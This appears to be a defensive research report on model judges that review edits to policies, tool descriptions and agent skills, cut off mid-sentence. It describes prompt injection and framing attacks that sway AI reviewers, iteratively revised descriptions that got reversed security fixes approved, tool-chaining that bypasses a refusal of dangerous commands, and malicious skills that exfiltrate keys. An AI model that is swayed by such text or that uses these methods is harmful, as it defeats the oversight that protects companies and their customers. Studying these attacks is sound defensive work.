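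Companies published accounts of eight of the revisions, but these accounts did not identify 64 percent of the material changes (252 of 392). In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general subject but not the particular change. The accounts missed 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" and the years 2020–2024 from a threshold for how much a model speeds up research, and its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

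A judge should therefore check an author's summary against the diff. It also needs to see related documents. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its main framework to a separate compliance document, so a reviewer who compared only versions of the framework would see a deletion. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar moves, such as xAI moving European privacy rights to an addendum.

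The privacy study also shows how small a substantive edit can be. One policy changed "Social Media Pages" to "social media pages/activity". The policy now covers what people do on social media as well as the pages themselves, though the edit looks like tidying. A rule that ignores short edits would miss it. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of searching through successive versions of documents, used such a rule for statutes, building questions only from changes that added or removed at least a sentence. That threshold is reasonable for testing search but too high for reviewing edits.

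Zhu's study is somewhat encouraging about using models to judge such changes. A Claude model did the first round of coding with the codebook, and three repeat runs agreed closely on which changes were material (0.92 to 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On a sample of 50, two other Claude models agreed almost as well, or perfectly, with the final labels. They agreed much less with the final labels on whether a company's account had disclosed a change (0.59 and 0.60).

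Only Zhu checked the labels, and models from the same family can make the same mistakes. Still, a precise written definition can produce consistent verdicts. *Redlines* published by the company also help. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written accounts did not identify two of them.

### How lawyers compare

Lawyers also make mistakes, so a language model needn't be a perfect judge to be useful. In a February 2025 study by Vals AI, lawyers who didn't know they were being tested met 79.7 percent of the criteria for redlining, while two legal AI products met 65.0 and 53.6 percent. The lawyers had two weeks for the assignments, and a language model graded everyone's answers. On four other tasks, including answering questions about documents and summarising them, at least one product scored higher than the lawyers.

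Drafting results were closer. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable on 22 of 30 tasks (73.3 percent) and the best lawyer on 21 (70 percent).

Neither study measured how often lawyers approve a harmful edit or flag a harmless one. CLAUSE showed its human reviewers each planted flaw with an explanation, so they only had to confirm it. RedlineBench uses attorneys' work as the answer key, so it can't measure their errors. A company can compare a model judge with its own lawyers by giving both the same planted edits, with the time limits the lawyers normally have.

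### What speed and coverage are worth

The strongest argument for model review is that it makes far more checking affordable. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to find 41 types of clause in 102 contracts, the longest about 300,000 characters. They estimated that GPT-4.1 would cost about $50 for the whole set, or roughly 50 cents per contract. At that price, a company can check every amendment against the full contract, including minor ones that no lawyer would otherwise read.

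Even finding the relevant clauses was error-prone. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 fully captured about 69 percent of them, with a precision of about 60 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was similar, at about 71 percent, but its precision was only about 38 percent. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

False alarms can also be easier for a lawyer to correct than missed problems. If a language model quotes the two clauses it flags as conflicting, a lawyer can often dismiss a false alarm within minutes. If the model approves an amendment that breaks a definition forty pages away, the lawyer has no quoted clauses to check and would have to reread the contract to find the mistake.

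## Reviewing tool descriptions and agent skills

An instruction to send files to a stranger would stand out in a contract, but it can easily go unnoticed in a tool description or skill, which consists largely of instructions. Suppose a support assistant has a refund tool whose description includes "Before issuing a refund, call check_order to confirm the purchase." An edit adds, "Then call log_case to send the customer's details to the audit server." Both sentences are instructions to use another tool as part of the job. The second is harmful only if whoever runs the audit server shouldn't have those details, and a reviewer can't tell from the description who runs it.

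### Why ordinary defences misfire

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as an order hidden in a web page. Many defences against it look for instructions where there should only be data. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, point out that this approach fails for skills, because a skill is made of instructions and a harmful instruction inherits the authority of the rest. They tested Attention Tracker, which flags text that draws a model's attention away from its real instructions. It scored 0.564 for ranking malicious skills above benign ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

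Tool descriptions cause the same problem. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports that PromptLocate, a published injection detector, flagged every benign tool description it was tested on. The detector looks for text that directs a model to do something, and tool descriptions are meant to do that.

### Reading one version or comparing two

Most published scanners appear to read only the current version of a text. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for the Model Context Protocol, describes MCP-Shield and Cisco's MCP Scanner as tools that look for poisoned descriptions and other signs of attack. MCP-Scan is an exception because it also covers rug pulls (changes made after approval).

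The software that runs agents doesn't fill this gap. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the twelve frameworks they studied compares a tool's description with the one the server sent before. They reported the rug-pull problem to the maintainers of the protocol's developer kit, who rejected the report and replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". According to *ChainWatch* (2026), the protocol doesn't require a log of tool calls, so a company may have no record of what an altered tool did.

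A scanner that reads only one version of the text can't detect that a refund limit has been removed. It also can't determine when a server that passed its first review needs another, unless something else, such as a stored hash, shows that the text has changed.

Shen and colleagues describe a slower attack, in which a series of small changes, none of which would raise an alarm on its own, turns a harmless tool into a malicious one. A judge that compares each version only with the one before could miss this too. It should also compare each version with the last one that a person reviewed in full.

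Comparing versions can also reduce false alarms, because the judge doesn't need to flag an odd-looking sentence again once a person has cleared it.

None of the detectors compared below received an approved version alongside the new one, so their error rates measure how well they screen a new tool or skill.

### Scanners for tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner checks for three things: a command followed by a tool name or web address, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions. The first check caught all 20 of the rejected attacks and flagged 6 benign descriptions. The other two caught no further attacks and added 3 false alarms, so the scanner would have done better without them.

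Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that name a sibling tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Naming a sibling tool is good practice because it helps the model choose the right one. The Wilson interval for the 7.2 percent false-alarm rate runs from about 4 to 13 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 125 descriptions came from only ten servers.

In some of the 25 missed attacks, the harmful text was outside the description, for example in a tool's response. In others, it was phrased as a policy statement or written in another language. The number of misses doesn't measure the damage they would do, because some kinds of attack succeed far more often than others. The scanner missed foreign-language attacks disguised as compliance steps, a kind that succeeded in 66 percent of trials. It also missed text hidden in invisible characters, but that kind of attack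 failed in all 209 trials.

A language model can read German and recognise a false claim about compliance, so it should catch some of what fixed patterns miss. In Shaikh and Montaruli's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly referred to the poisoned description in 223 refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the malicious instruction in only ten attacks, and in four of those it first called the text a prompt injection. Those four cases are failures for an executor, but a judge that wrote the same comment would have been right, because a judge only has to flag the text.

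Dai and colleagues tested five detectors on descriptions wrapped in a conspicuous "IMPORTANT" tag. The three detectors that include keyword rules caught all of them. A language model asked to look for injected instructions caught 90 percent on one set of tools and 72 percent on another. A second prompt, which asked about suspicious intent, caught 4 percent on the first set and none on the second. No detector caught more than 6.36 percent of the descriptions tuned to read as ordinary. The results tables give no false alarm rates for these five detectors, so it isn't clear how many harmless but emphatic descriptions they would flag.

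A model's reports about a tool's code need checking too. Zha, Li and colleagues (*Agent Smith in Action*, 2026) looked for security flaws in the source code of 100 MCP servers. A model working alone reported 118 flaws in single tools, and the researchers could reproduce 58 of them (49 percent). Their system, SCAN-MCP, gives the model the relevant code for each tool and filters the flaws it proposes. SCAN-MCP was right in 105 of 130 cases (81 percent).

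Those percentages measure precision. The paper doesn't report recall, but the overlap between the two methods limits how high it could be. Together they found 149 distinct confirmed flaws in single tools, and both methods found only 14 of them. The model alone therefore found less than 40 percent of the known flaws. These flaws were in the code of servers assumed to be honest, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would spot a harmful description.

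### Scanners for skills

The evidence on skills is better because several studies report both recall and false alarms. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, compared eight scanner set-ups on three datasets:

- MalSkillBench has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The malicious ones include attacks found in public and attacks that researchers constructed.
- SkillTrustBench draws on skills from public sources. The comparison used 2,863 malicious and 1,643 benign ones and left out 1,014 labelled "suspicious", which probably made the test easier.
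- The registry set, MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, has 157 malicious skills from public registries, which researchers confirmed by running them, and 299 benign skills from the same registries.

Each cell in the table gives recall first and then the false alarm rate, in percent.

| Scanner | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | Registry set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 26 / 12 | 71 / 14 | 7 / 4 |
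| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 91 / 46 | 95 / 44 | 82 / 26 |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 48 / 21 | 87 / 28 | 16 / 14 |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with a model | 64 / 27 | 92 / 42 | 21 / 21 |
| SkillWard | 61 / 1 | 82 / 1 | 7 / 0.3 |
| Skill-Vetter | 88 / 51 | 92 / 41 | 89 / 24 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 91 / 23 | 90 / 24 | 87 / 17 |
| SKILLLITE | 87 / 5 | 96 / 5 | 74 / 5 |

Cisco's scanner with a model catches 95 percent of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench but flags 44 percent of the benign ones. On the registry set, SkillSpector with a model flags malicious and benign skills at the same rate, so its flags don't help tell them apart.

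SKILLLITE has the best balance on the first two datasets. It first uses ordinary programs to search every file for sensitive operations, such as reading passwords or skipping a confirmation step. A small language model then reads SKILL.md and lists what the skill is for and which abilities it should need. Finally, the model receives the suspicious findings with their surrounding text and decides whether the skill's purpose explains them.

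This preparation helps a small model greatly. When Ou and colleagues gave Gemma 4 E4B the skills without it and asked for a verdict, the model caught 47 percent of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and 4 percent of those in the registry set. With SKILLLITE's preparation, it caught 87 and 74 percent. Most of the other model-based scanners in the table also ran on Gemma, and they might do better with a stronger model.

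Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, tested scanners on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, using GPT-5.3-Codex wherever a scanner needed a model. Cisco's scanner caught 96 percent of the malicious skills but also flagged 23 percent of the benign ones. A stronger model therefore didn't eliminate the false alarms, though the skills were different from Ou and colleagues'. Two scanners that rely on fixed rules flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones.

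The researchers' own system, MalSkills, traces how data moves between a skill's files and asks a model to judge the result. They ran it with five models on the same 200 skills:

| Model inside MalSkills | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 92% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 14% |

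With only 100 malicious skills, the difference between 92 and 95 percent recall could easily be chance, but the difference between 5 and 24 percent false alarms is far too large for that. A company that switches to a cheaper model inside the same scanner could get about five times as many false alarms, so it should repeat the test before switching.

### From benchmarks to public registries

All eight set-ups in Ou and colleagues' comparison had lower recall on the registry set than on SkillTrustBench. Recall fell by about 3 points for AI-Infra-Guard and Skill-Vetter and 75 points for SkillWard. False alarm rates were also lower for all eight, which suggests that the registry skills, both malicious and benign, contain fewer of the features that trigger scanners.

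The ranking also changes. On MalSkillBench, SKILLLITE's balanced accuracy is 91 percent and AI-Infra-Guard's is 84. On the registry set, AI-Infra-Guard is slightly ahead, with 85 percent against 84. Someone who chose SKILLLITE for its lead on the constructed attacks might see no advantage in practice.

MalSkills was also more accurate in flagging skills on a test set than in public registries. On the balanced test set, 95 percent of its flags were correct. When Wang and colleagues ran it on 150,108 skills from seven public registries, it flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them (65 percent). The confirmed share ranged from 230 of 252 flags on ClawHub to 25 of 97 on Skills Directory.

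Precision was bound to fall in a registry, where malicious skills are much rarer, but it fell less than expected from the test results. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, MalSkills would have flagged about 7,500 benign skills, but it flagged 220. Ordinary registry skills seem much easier to clear than the benign skills in the test. The number of malicious skills MalSkills missed is unknown because the researchers reviewed only the skills it flagged.

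Etteib and colleagues designed their detector, Locate-and-Judge, to scan whole registries with little compute. It cuts a skill into short passages and uses a small model to measure how much attention each passage draws. They assume that a harmful instruction can't work unless the model attends to it. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judges each of the five passages that draw the most attention. The system flags the skill if any passage scores above a threshold.

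The laboratory test used 120 benign skills and 21 with planted instructions. A strict threshold was chosen to avoid false alarms on a separate set of skills.

| Method | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 4 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Judge reads every passage | 10 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Judge reads the top 5 passages | 11 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Judge reads the top 10 passages | 12 of 21 | 0 of 120 |

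The last three rows differ by one skill each, so this test doesn't show that selecting passages improves recall. The top five passages included the planted instruction in 18 of the 21 skills, but the system flagged only 11. So in at least seven of the ten misses, the judge was given the harmful text but didn't flag it.

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three registries for an estimated $34. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as false alarms, and could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83 percent excludes the security tools and the disputed cases. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36 percent of the 359 reviewed.

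Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 concealed their purpose, such as a "secure credential backup" that uploaded private keys. Locate-and-Judge caught 68 of these (83 percent), but the same judge caught only 37 (45 percent) when it read each skill in full. This suggests that a judge may do better with a few relevant passages than with pages of harmless documentation around them. That is a reason to show a change reviewer the edited passages on their own as well as in context.

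Those recall figures, however, count only malicious skills that one of the two methods had already flagged, so they leave out any that both missed. Recall on planted instructions was 52 percent, and the true figure in a registry could be even lower.

Two commercial scanners did much worse on a reviewed sample of 65 malicious skills. SkillSpector caught 13 (20 percent) and Cisco's scanner caught 10 (15 percent). Ou and colleagues found a similar rate for SkillSpector on the registry set, but 82 percent for Cisco's scanner when it used a model, so a scanner's settings can matter as much as the choice of scanner.

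### Harm that depends on facts outside the text

Detectors do well when the wording makes the harm clear, but poorly when the harm depends on information outside the text. SKILLLITE caught 99 percent of the skills in MalSkillBench that open a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It more often missed skills that redirect the agent's role or goals. MalSkills mostly missed attacks that worked through documentation, for example by steering users to an outside download.

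Skills without code are also harder to classify. On SkillTrustBench, SKILLLITE's F1 score was 0.95 for skills with code in one programming language and 0.80 for skills with no code. On the registry set, its score for skills with no code was 0.46, the best of the eight set-ups. Missing code can't be the only reason for that low score, since SKILLLITE scored only 0.47 on registry skills with code in several languages. The results are still discouraging for anyone who wants to review edits to prose.

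One of the malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues found is described as a stock-analysis tool, but it sends every request through a proxy, an intermediate server that can read and alter the traffic. One configuration line sets the proxy. Many companies use proxies for good reasons, so a judge that saw this line added to an approved skill would need to know who runs the server to tell whether the change was benign.

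Two harmless descriptions can also be dangerous together. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as deletion. An attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command into a file and the second to run that file. They confirmed 19 such chains across their 100 servers. When they used only the last tool in each chain, the harmful effect never occurred. A judge that receives only the changed description can't find this kind of problem, so it should also see the descriptions of the other tools the agent can use.

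Missing context causes false alarms too. Etteib and colleagues' detectors flagged some benign skills that were warnings about malware and others that contained fake passwords for testing. These skills used wording similar to an attack's, but for a harmless purpose.

Telling the judge what a skill is for can therefore help in both directions. When Ou and colleagues removed the step in which SKILLLITE infers a skill's purpose, its recall on SkillTrustBench fell from 96 to 29 percent. SKILLLITE has to infer the purpose from SKILL.md, which an attacker may have written. A company reviewing its own tools can state the purpose itself and list the servers that may receive customers' data. A judge could use that list to check whether the refund tool's "audit server" belongs to the company.

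## Checking whether the text can sway its judge

A list of approved servers protects customers' data only if the judge relies on it. Whoever writes the refund tool's description could add that the security team has already cleared the audit server, and the judge might accept this claim.

An ordinary program keeps its rules separate from the data it processes. A language model acting as judge receives the company's instructions, the approved text, the proposed text and the author's explanation as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the company's instructions priority. Training makes a model likely to respect those markers, but nothing guarantees that it will. A specification also contains instructions of its own, which the judge has to understand without following.

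An author can exploit this through prompt injection, where the reviewed text tells the judge what verdict to give, or through framing, where it describes the change as routine, urgent or already approved. A filter that looks for commands may catch prompt injection, but framing contains no commands to detect.

### Commands aimed at the judge

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and distinguishes content authors, who control only the text under review, from people who can change the judge's prompt. Access to the prompt makes an attack more likely to work. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested four kinds of attack on five models and counted an attack as successful if the judge's score moved by at least two points or its verdict changed. Depending on the attack, content authors succeeded in 36 to 53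 percent of attempts, and people with access to the prompt in 47 to 69 percent.

The table gives some of the success rates that Al Masoud and colleagues collected, with two figures from Maloyan and Namiot's own results.

| Judge | Model released | What the author submitted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | Text that a computer had optimised against a smaller model | 88% |
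| GPT-4 | 2023 | Text that a computer had optimised against a smaller model | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | The strongest of Maloyan and Namiot's four attacks | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | The strongest of Maloyan and Namiot's four attacks | 43% |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 and others | 2024–2025 | Answers with almost no content | Up to 80% |

In the last row, the judges were supposed to check solutions to problems, but they accepted answers that contained neither a solution nor a command.

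Current frontier models resist crude injection far better than earlier ones. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then added a note to the worse answer, addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts. It reversed 1.1 percent of GPT-5.6's with reasoning and 2.3 percent without. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, a similarly simple command succeeded in 32 percent of attempts against GPT-4 and 30 percent against Claude 3 Opus. They defined success more loosely, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

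Cheaper judges vary widely in their resistance to injection. The same note reversed 2.3 percent of Claude Haiku 5.5's correct verdicts and 77.3 percent of those from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability without writing any text, and found reversal rates from 0 to 49 percent. The most vulnerable of these, Mercury-Decide, was more accurate than Haiku on all three main benchmarks. A company therefore can't infer a judge's resistance to injection from its accuracy on material without injections.

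The low rates also come from a fixed note, not from an author who had practised on the same model.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average attack success rate of 82.8 percent against GPT-5, but it defines success broadly. An attack counts as a success if the judge's score rises at all relative to an automatic measure of the answer's quality. This includes cases where the inserted text lowers the quality measure and GPT-5 leaves its score unchanged. The average relative gain was about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would rarely push a score past an approval threshold.

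### Text that people can't see

Most of these experiments used short answers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested longer prose by having 12 models review 898 research papers. The researchers hid a request for a favourable review by using a font that displayed it to human readers as an ordinary copyright line, while software still extracted the request. When the hidden text was added to papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, scores rose for 76 percent of them with Gemini 3 Flash, 68 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 9.5 percent with GPT-5.4. Some of GPT-5.4's increases may be random variation. The researchers don't report how often its scores rose when it reviewed an unaltered paper twice.

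A PDF contract could carry hidden text in the same way, and the lawyer and the judge model would then be reviewing different documents. Extracting the plain text first and showing the lawyer a diff of that text removes the discrepancy, whichever model is used.

### Edits to the judge's own instructions

The judge's prompt is also a specification, and people edit it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which an automated search made small changes to the scoring guide of a judge built on Qwen3-14B. The judge still did well on the benchmark its owners would use to check it. On other material, its accuracy fell by up to 9.5 percent for helpfulness and 27.9 percent for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the altered guides higher in quality than the originals.

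So neither a familiar benchmark nor a careful reader is enough to catch a harmful edit to the judge's instructions. A company should restrict who can change those instructions and, after every change, retest the judge on the planted edits, including the held-out cases.

### Descriptions that make a harmful change look routine

The best evidence on framing comes from software, where a reviewer sees a proposed code change along with its author's description. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether that description can get harmful code approved. They prepared changes that undid the fixes for 33 security flaws in 20 real projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review product, reviewed the other 16.

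With a neutral description, Claude Code approved 1 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit approved 3 of its 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a fault in the product. Adding a stock claim, such as an appeal to the author's expertise, turned a rejection into an approval in only 1 of 264 attempts, and five repeat reviews all rejected that change. Some claims backfired because the reviewer compared them with the code and reported the contradiction.

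Descriptions tailored to each change did much better. A language model's first drafts won approval for 15 of the 33 changes. The model then revised each rejected description in response to the reviewer's comments, for up to ten rounds, which raised the total to 32. These approvals recurred in 76 percent of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66 percent of those by CodeRabbit.

Feedback from the reviewer made a large difference. For each of the 17 changes that had needed revision, the researchers also tried ten fresh drafts written without feedback. Only 7 of the 17 changes had even one of these drafts approved.

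All the revising took place on private copies of the projects, at an average cost of under $2 a round, so only the finished version would have reached a real project. A company faces the same problem if someone writing an edit can run the judge's model with similar instructions. Keeping the judge's prompt private makes it harder to practise this way, but a colleague who can submit edits repeatedly could practise on the real judge. If the company logged rejected submissions, it could at least see that someone had been trying.

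### Which claims reviewers accept

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared 15 framings. They too reversed real security fixes, and had language models describe each change in every framing. Eight models then reviewed the changes. Their instructions didn't mention security, and they could search the rest of the code before deciding.

The three strongest reviewers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5) rejected roughly 70 percent or more of the harmful changes under every framing. The other five rejected fewer than 40 percent when the description cited an earlier approval, a compatibility requirement or a bug that the change supposedly fixed.

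How well a framing worked depended largely on whether the reviewer could check its claims. The table shows the pattern in the code reviews alongside my equivalents for a refund policy.

| Kind of claim | Equivalent for a refund policy | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|
| The diff can contradict it | The edit only shortens the wording | They often noticed the contradiction |
| It depends on the rest of the document | Another section already requires a manager's approval | Weaker models often repeated the claim without checking it |
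| It depends on outside records | The finance director has already agreed | Weaker models often deferred to it |
| It applies pressure | Customers are suffering from the delay | Responses varied widely between models |

Framing can matter even when a model is able to recognise the harm. GLM-5 was most vulnerable to claims of prior approval, but it rejected more than 80 percent of the code changes it had approved on that basis when they were presented under other framings.

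The differences between framings may be larger than these results suggest. Melo and colleagues kept only the 1,062 of 2,250 submissions that had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano in a first round, to concentrate on hard cases. A submission with an unpersuasive description would usually pass that filter only if its code was hard to assess, so the weaker framings were left with harder code. The filter also puts Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano at a disadvantage in the final comparison. Every submission was harmful, so the test cannot measure false alarm rates.

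The claim of prior approval matters most for specifications, because whether a new refund limit is benign can depend on whether the finance director requested it. An editor's statement that the director agreed needs to be checked, either with the director or against an approval record the editor can't alter.

### Withholding the author's account

Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated their successful attacks after removing what the author had written about the change, including the description, the commit message (a short note saved with the change) and comments inside the code. The table counts harmful changes that the reviewer didn't reject. Three verdicts in the third row were unclear, and the rest were approvals.

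| What the reviewer received | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 1 | 3 |
| Full persuasive account | 17 | 15 |
| Description removed | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message removed | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments removed | 1 | 4 |
| All three removed | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description, commit message and comments returned both reviewers to the results they had with a neutral description. This is the strongest result for any remedy against framing, though it comes from only 33 changes. When only the description was removed, CodeRabbit still approved most of the changes, because the commit message and comments contained the same argument.

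That is a serious limitation for prose. A program runs the same without its comments, so a reviewer can delete them safely. In a tool description, the justification may be part of the text that the executor reads, like the fraud-detection purpose in Microsoft's invoice example. A reviewer who removed it would be judging a different specification from the one the company is about to use. Even if the company withholds the covering note, the judge still has to read any persuasive sentence that is itself one of the edits.

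The attackers had also written their covering notes expecting the reviewer to read them. An attacker who knew that the company discarded these notes would put more effort into the specification itself.

### What a truthful explanation is worth

Withholding the author's description of a change makes it harder for a judge to recognise legitimate changes, because most authors describe their changes honestly. Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't measure how many benign changes the two reviewers would reject without a description, but another part of their study gives some idea.

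The study asked six models to look for security flaws in 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones. One version of the request was neutral. Another firmly stated that the file was free of the relevant kind of flaw, which was true only of the repaired files. The table shows the percentage of files flagged.

| Model | Vulnerable, neutral request | Vulnerable, told it is safe | Repaired, neutral request | Repaired, told it is safe |
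|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 3.6 | 96.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 8.5 | 68.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 53.8 | 95.2 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 79.4 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 71.2 |

With the neutral request, the models flagged nearly as many repaired files as vulnerable ones, so their high detection rates meant little. The assurance made them more reluctant to flag anything, which is why the first two columns look so bad, especially for GPT-4o-mini. But it also widened the gap between the flagging rates for vulnerable and repaired files, from about 2 points to 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 8 to 18 for Opus 4.5.

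In a sample of 240 flags on repaired files, a quarter pointed to a real flaw other than the one the project had fixed. The false alarm rates are therefore somewhat overstated, particularly for Opus 4.5, where more than half of the sampled flags were correct.

Given these figures, a company shouldn't discard explanations without measuring the effect on false alarms. The figures still don't justify trusting authors, since an attacker can write the same assurance as an honest colleague. One compromise is to have the judge list every altered obligation before it sees the explanation, then check each of the author's claims against that list. Melo and colleagues recommend extracting claims and verifying them in separate steps, but they didn't test this.

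### Marking the reviewed text as data

A common precaution is to put the reviewed text between markers and tell the judge to treat everything inside them as material to assess. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this and several other defences on judges of machine translation. The table shows, for each defence, the share of attacks that still succeeded and how well the judges still assessed honest text.

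| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around the text | 61% | 93% |
| Extra warning in the instructions | 62% | 93% |
| Separate model that screens for attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Splitting words into unusual fragments | 17% | 30% |

The markers had no measurable effect. Attack success was 1.4 points higher with them than without, which is well within the variation between languages. The absolute rates depend on the loose definition of success described earlier, but that doesn't affect the comparison with an undefended judge.

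Markers are still worth using, because they take almost no effort to add and prevent accidental confusion about where a document ends. Newer models may follow them more reliably. But the company shouldn't count them as a security control until it has tested them on its own judge.

The defences that worked would be hard to use on specifications. The screening model rejected a third of honest submissions, and it would probably do worse on text made of instructions, since one published detector flagged every benign tool description it was given. Splitting words into fragments makes text harder to read, and a change reviewer has to read closely enough to notice the difference between "must" and "should".

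### Using several judges

Several different models are harder to persuade than one. Maloyan and Namiot found that their strongest attack succeeded between 43 and 74 percent of the time against single models, 26.8 percent against a panel of five mixed models, and 19.3 percent against a panel of seven. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which restates the same data, gives 39.4 percent for a panel of three.

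This evidence is encouraging but limited. The description of the experiment lists only five models, so it isn't clear which seven formed the largest panel. All five are now old, and nobody has repeated the test with current models, on which simple injection already rarely works.

It also concerns commands, and a panel may help less against framing. In Melo and colleagues' experiment, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10 percent of harmful changes when they came with an emotional appeal, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80 percent. A panel containing both could benefit from their different weaknesses. But claims of prior approval worked on all five of the weaker reviewers, and adding a sixth model that can't see the approval records wouldn't fix that.

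### From code to policies and contracts

Both framing experiments used code, and their percentages don't transfer to prose. Removing a security check is harmful whatever the author writes about it, but a new refund limit may be what the company wants. Reviewers of prose therefore depend more on information about a change's purpose, so a false account of that purpose is more likely to mislead them.

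Questions about prose also tend to be less definite. Li, Xu and colleagues had judges choose between a good reference answer and a poor answer containing an attack. The judges failed to choose the reference in 70 percent of comparisons for text summaries, against 28 to 31 percent for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Some of those failures would have happened without an attack. Still, asking the judge whether any sentence still requires a manager's approval is probably safer than asking whether the policy is acceptable overall.

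### Measuring the effect on a particular judge

A company can measure framing with the planted edits and benign twins it already has. The judge reviews each edit twice, once without an explanation and once with a plausible one:

added misses = miss rate with explanation − miss rate without

avoided false alarms = false alarm rate without explanation − false alarm rate with

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiment on code files, the assurance raised the miss rate by 22 points and lowered the false alarm rate by 41 points. Both numbers are necessary, because a test with only harmful edits can't measure false alarms and would make every explanation seem to make the judge less accurate.

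The explanations should be tailored to the particular edits, and some should make claims that the judge can't verify from the documents. For the most sensitive specifications, a tester should also revise rejected explanations over several rounds. If tested only with Alexopoulos and colleagues' stock claims, both code reviewers would have scored almost perfectly, but after a few rounds of revision they approved 32 of 33 harmful changes.

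## Running the changed text to find what reading misses

Even a judge that authors can't sway may approve a harmful change, because some harm comes from how the system following the specification responds to the wording. For example, a support manager might add "Keep replies under 50 words" to a refund assistant's instructions. The sentence is clear, the manager has the authority to add it, and every refund rule stays in place. But if the assistant stops asking customers whether a charge is a duplicate in order to keep its replies short, a reviewer will discover this only by running the assistant with the new instructions.

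### Two length limits in Claude Code

Anthropic had a problem of this kind in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the company added two limits to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code: 25 words for text between tool calls, and 100 words for final responses unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. The company released the new prompt alongside Opus 4.7 on April 16.

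Users had been complaining since March that Claude Code was getting worse, which turned out to have several causes. While investigating, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On April 20, Anthropic withdrew the limits.

A judge that only read the change would have had little reason to reject it. The limits added obligations, but the prompt's owner had asked for them. An informed reader might have been wary, since Anthropic links the model's wordiness to better results on hard problems, but couldn't have known from reading the change how large the loss would be.

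Small losses are also hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of tasks under the old prompt and 67 percent under the new one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs roughly

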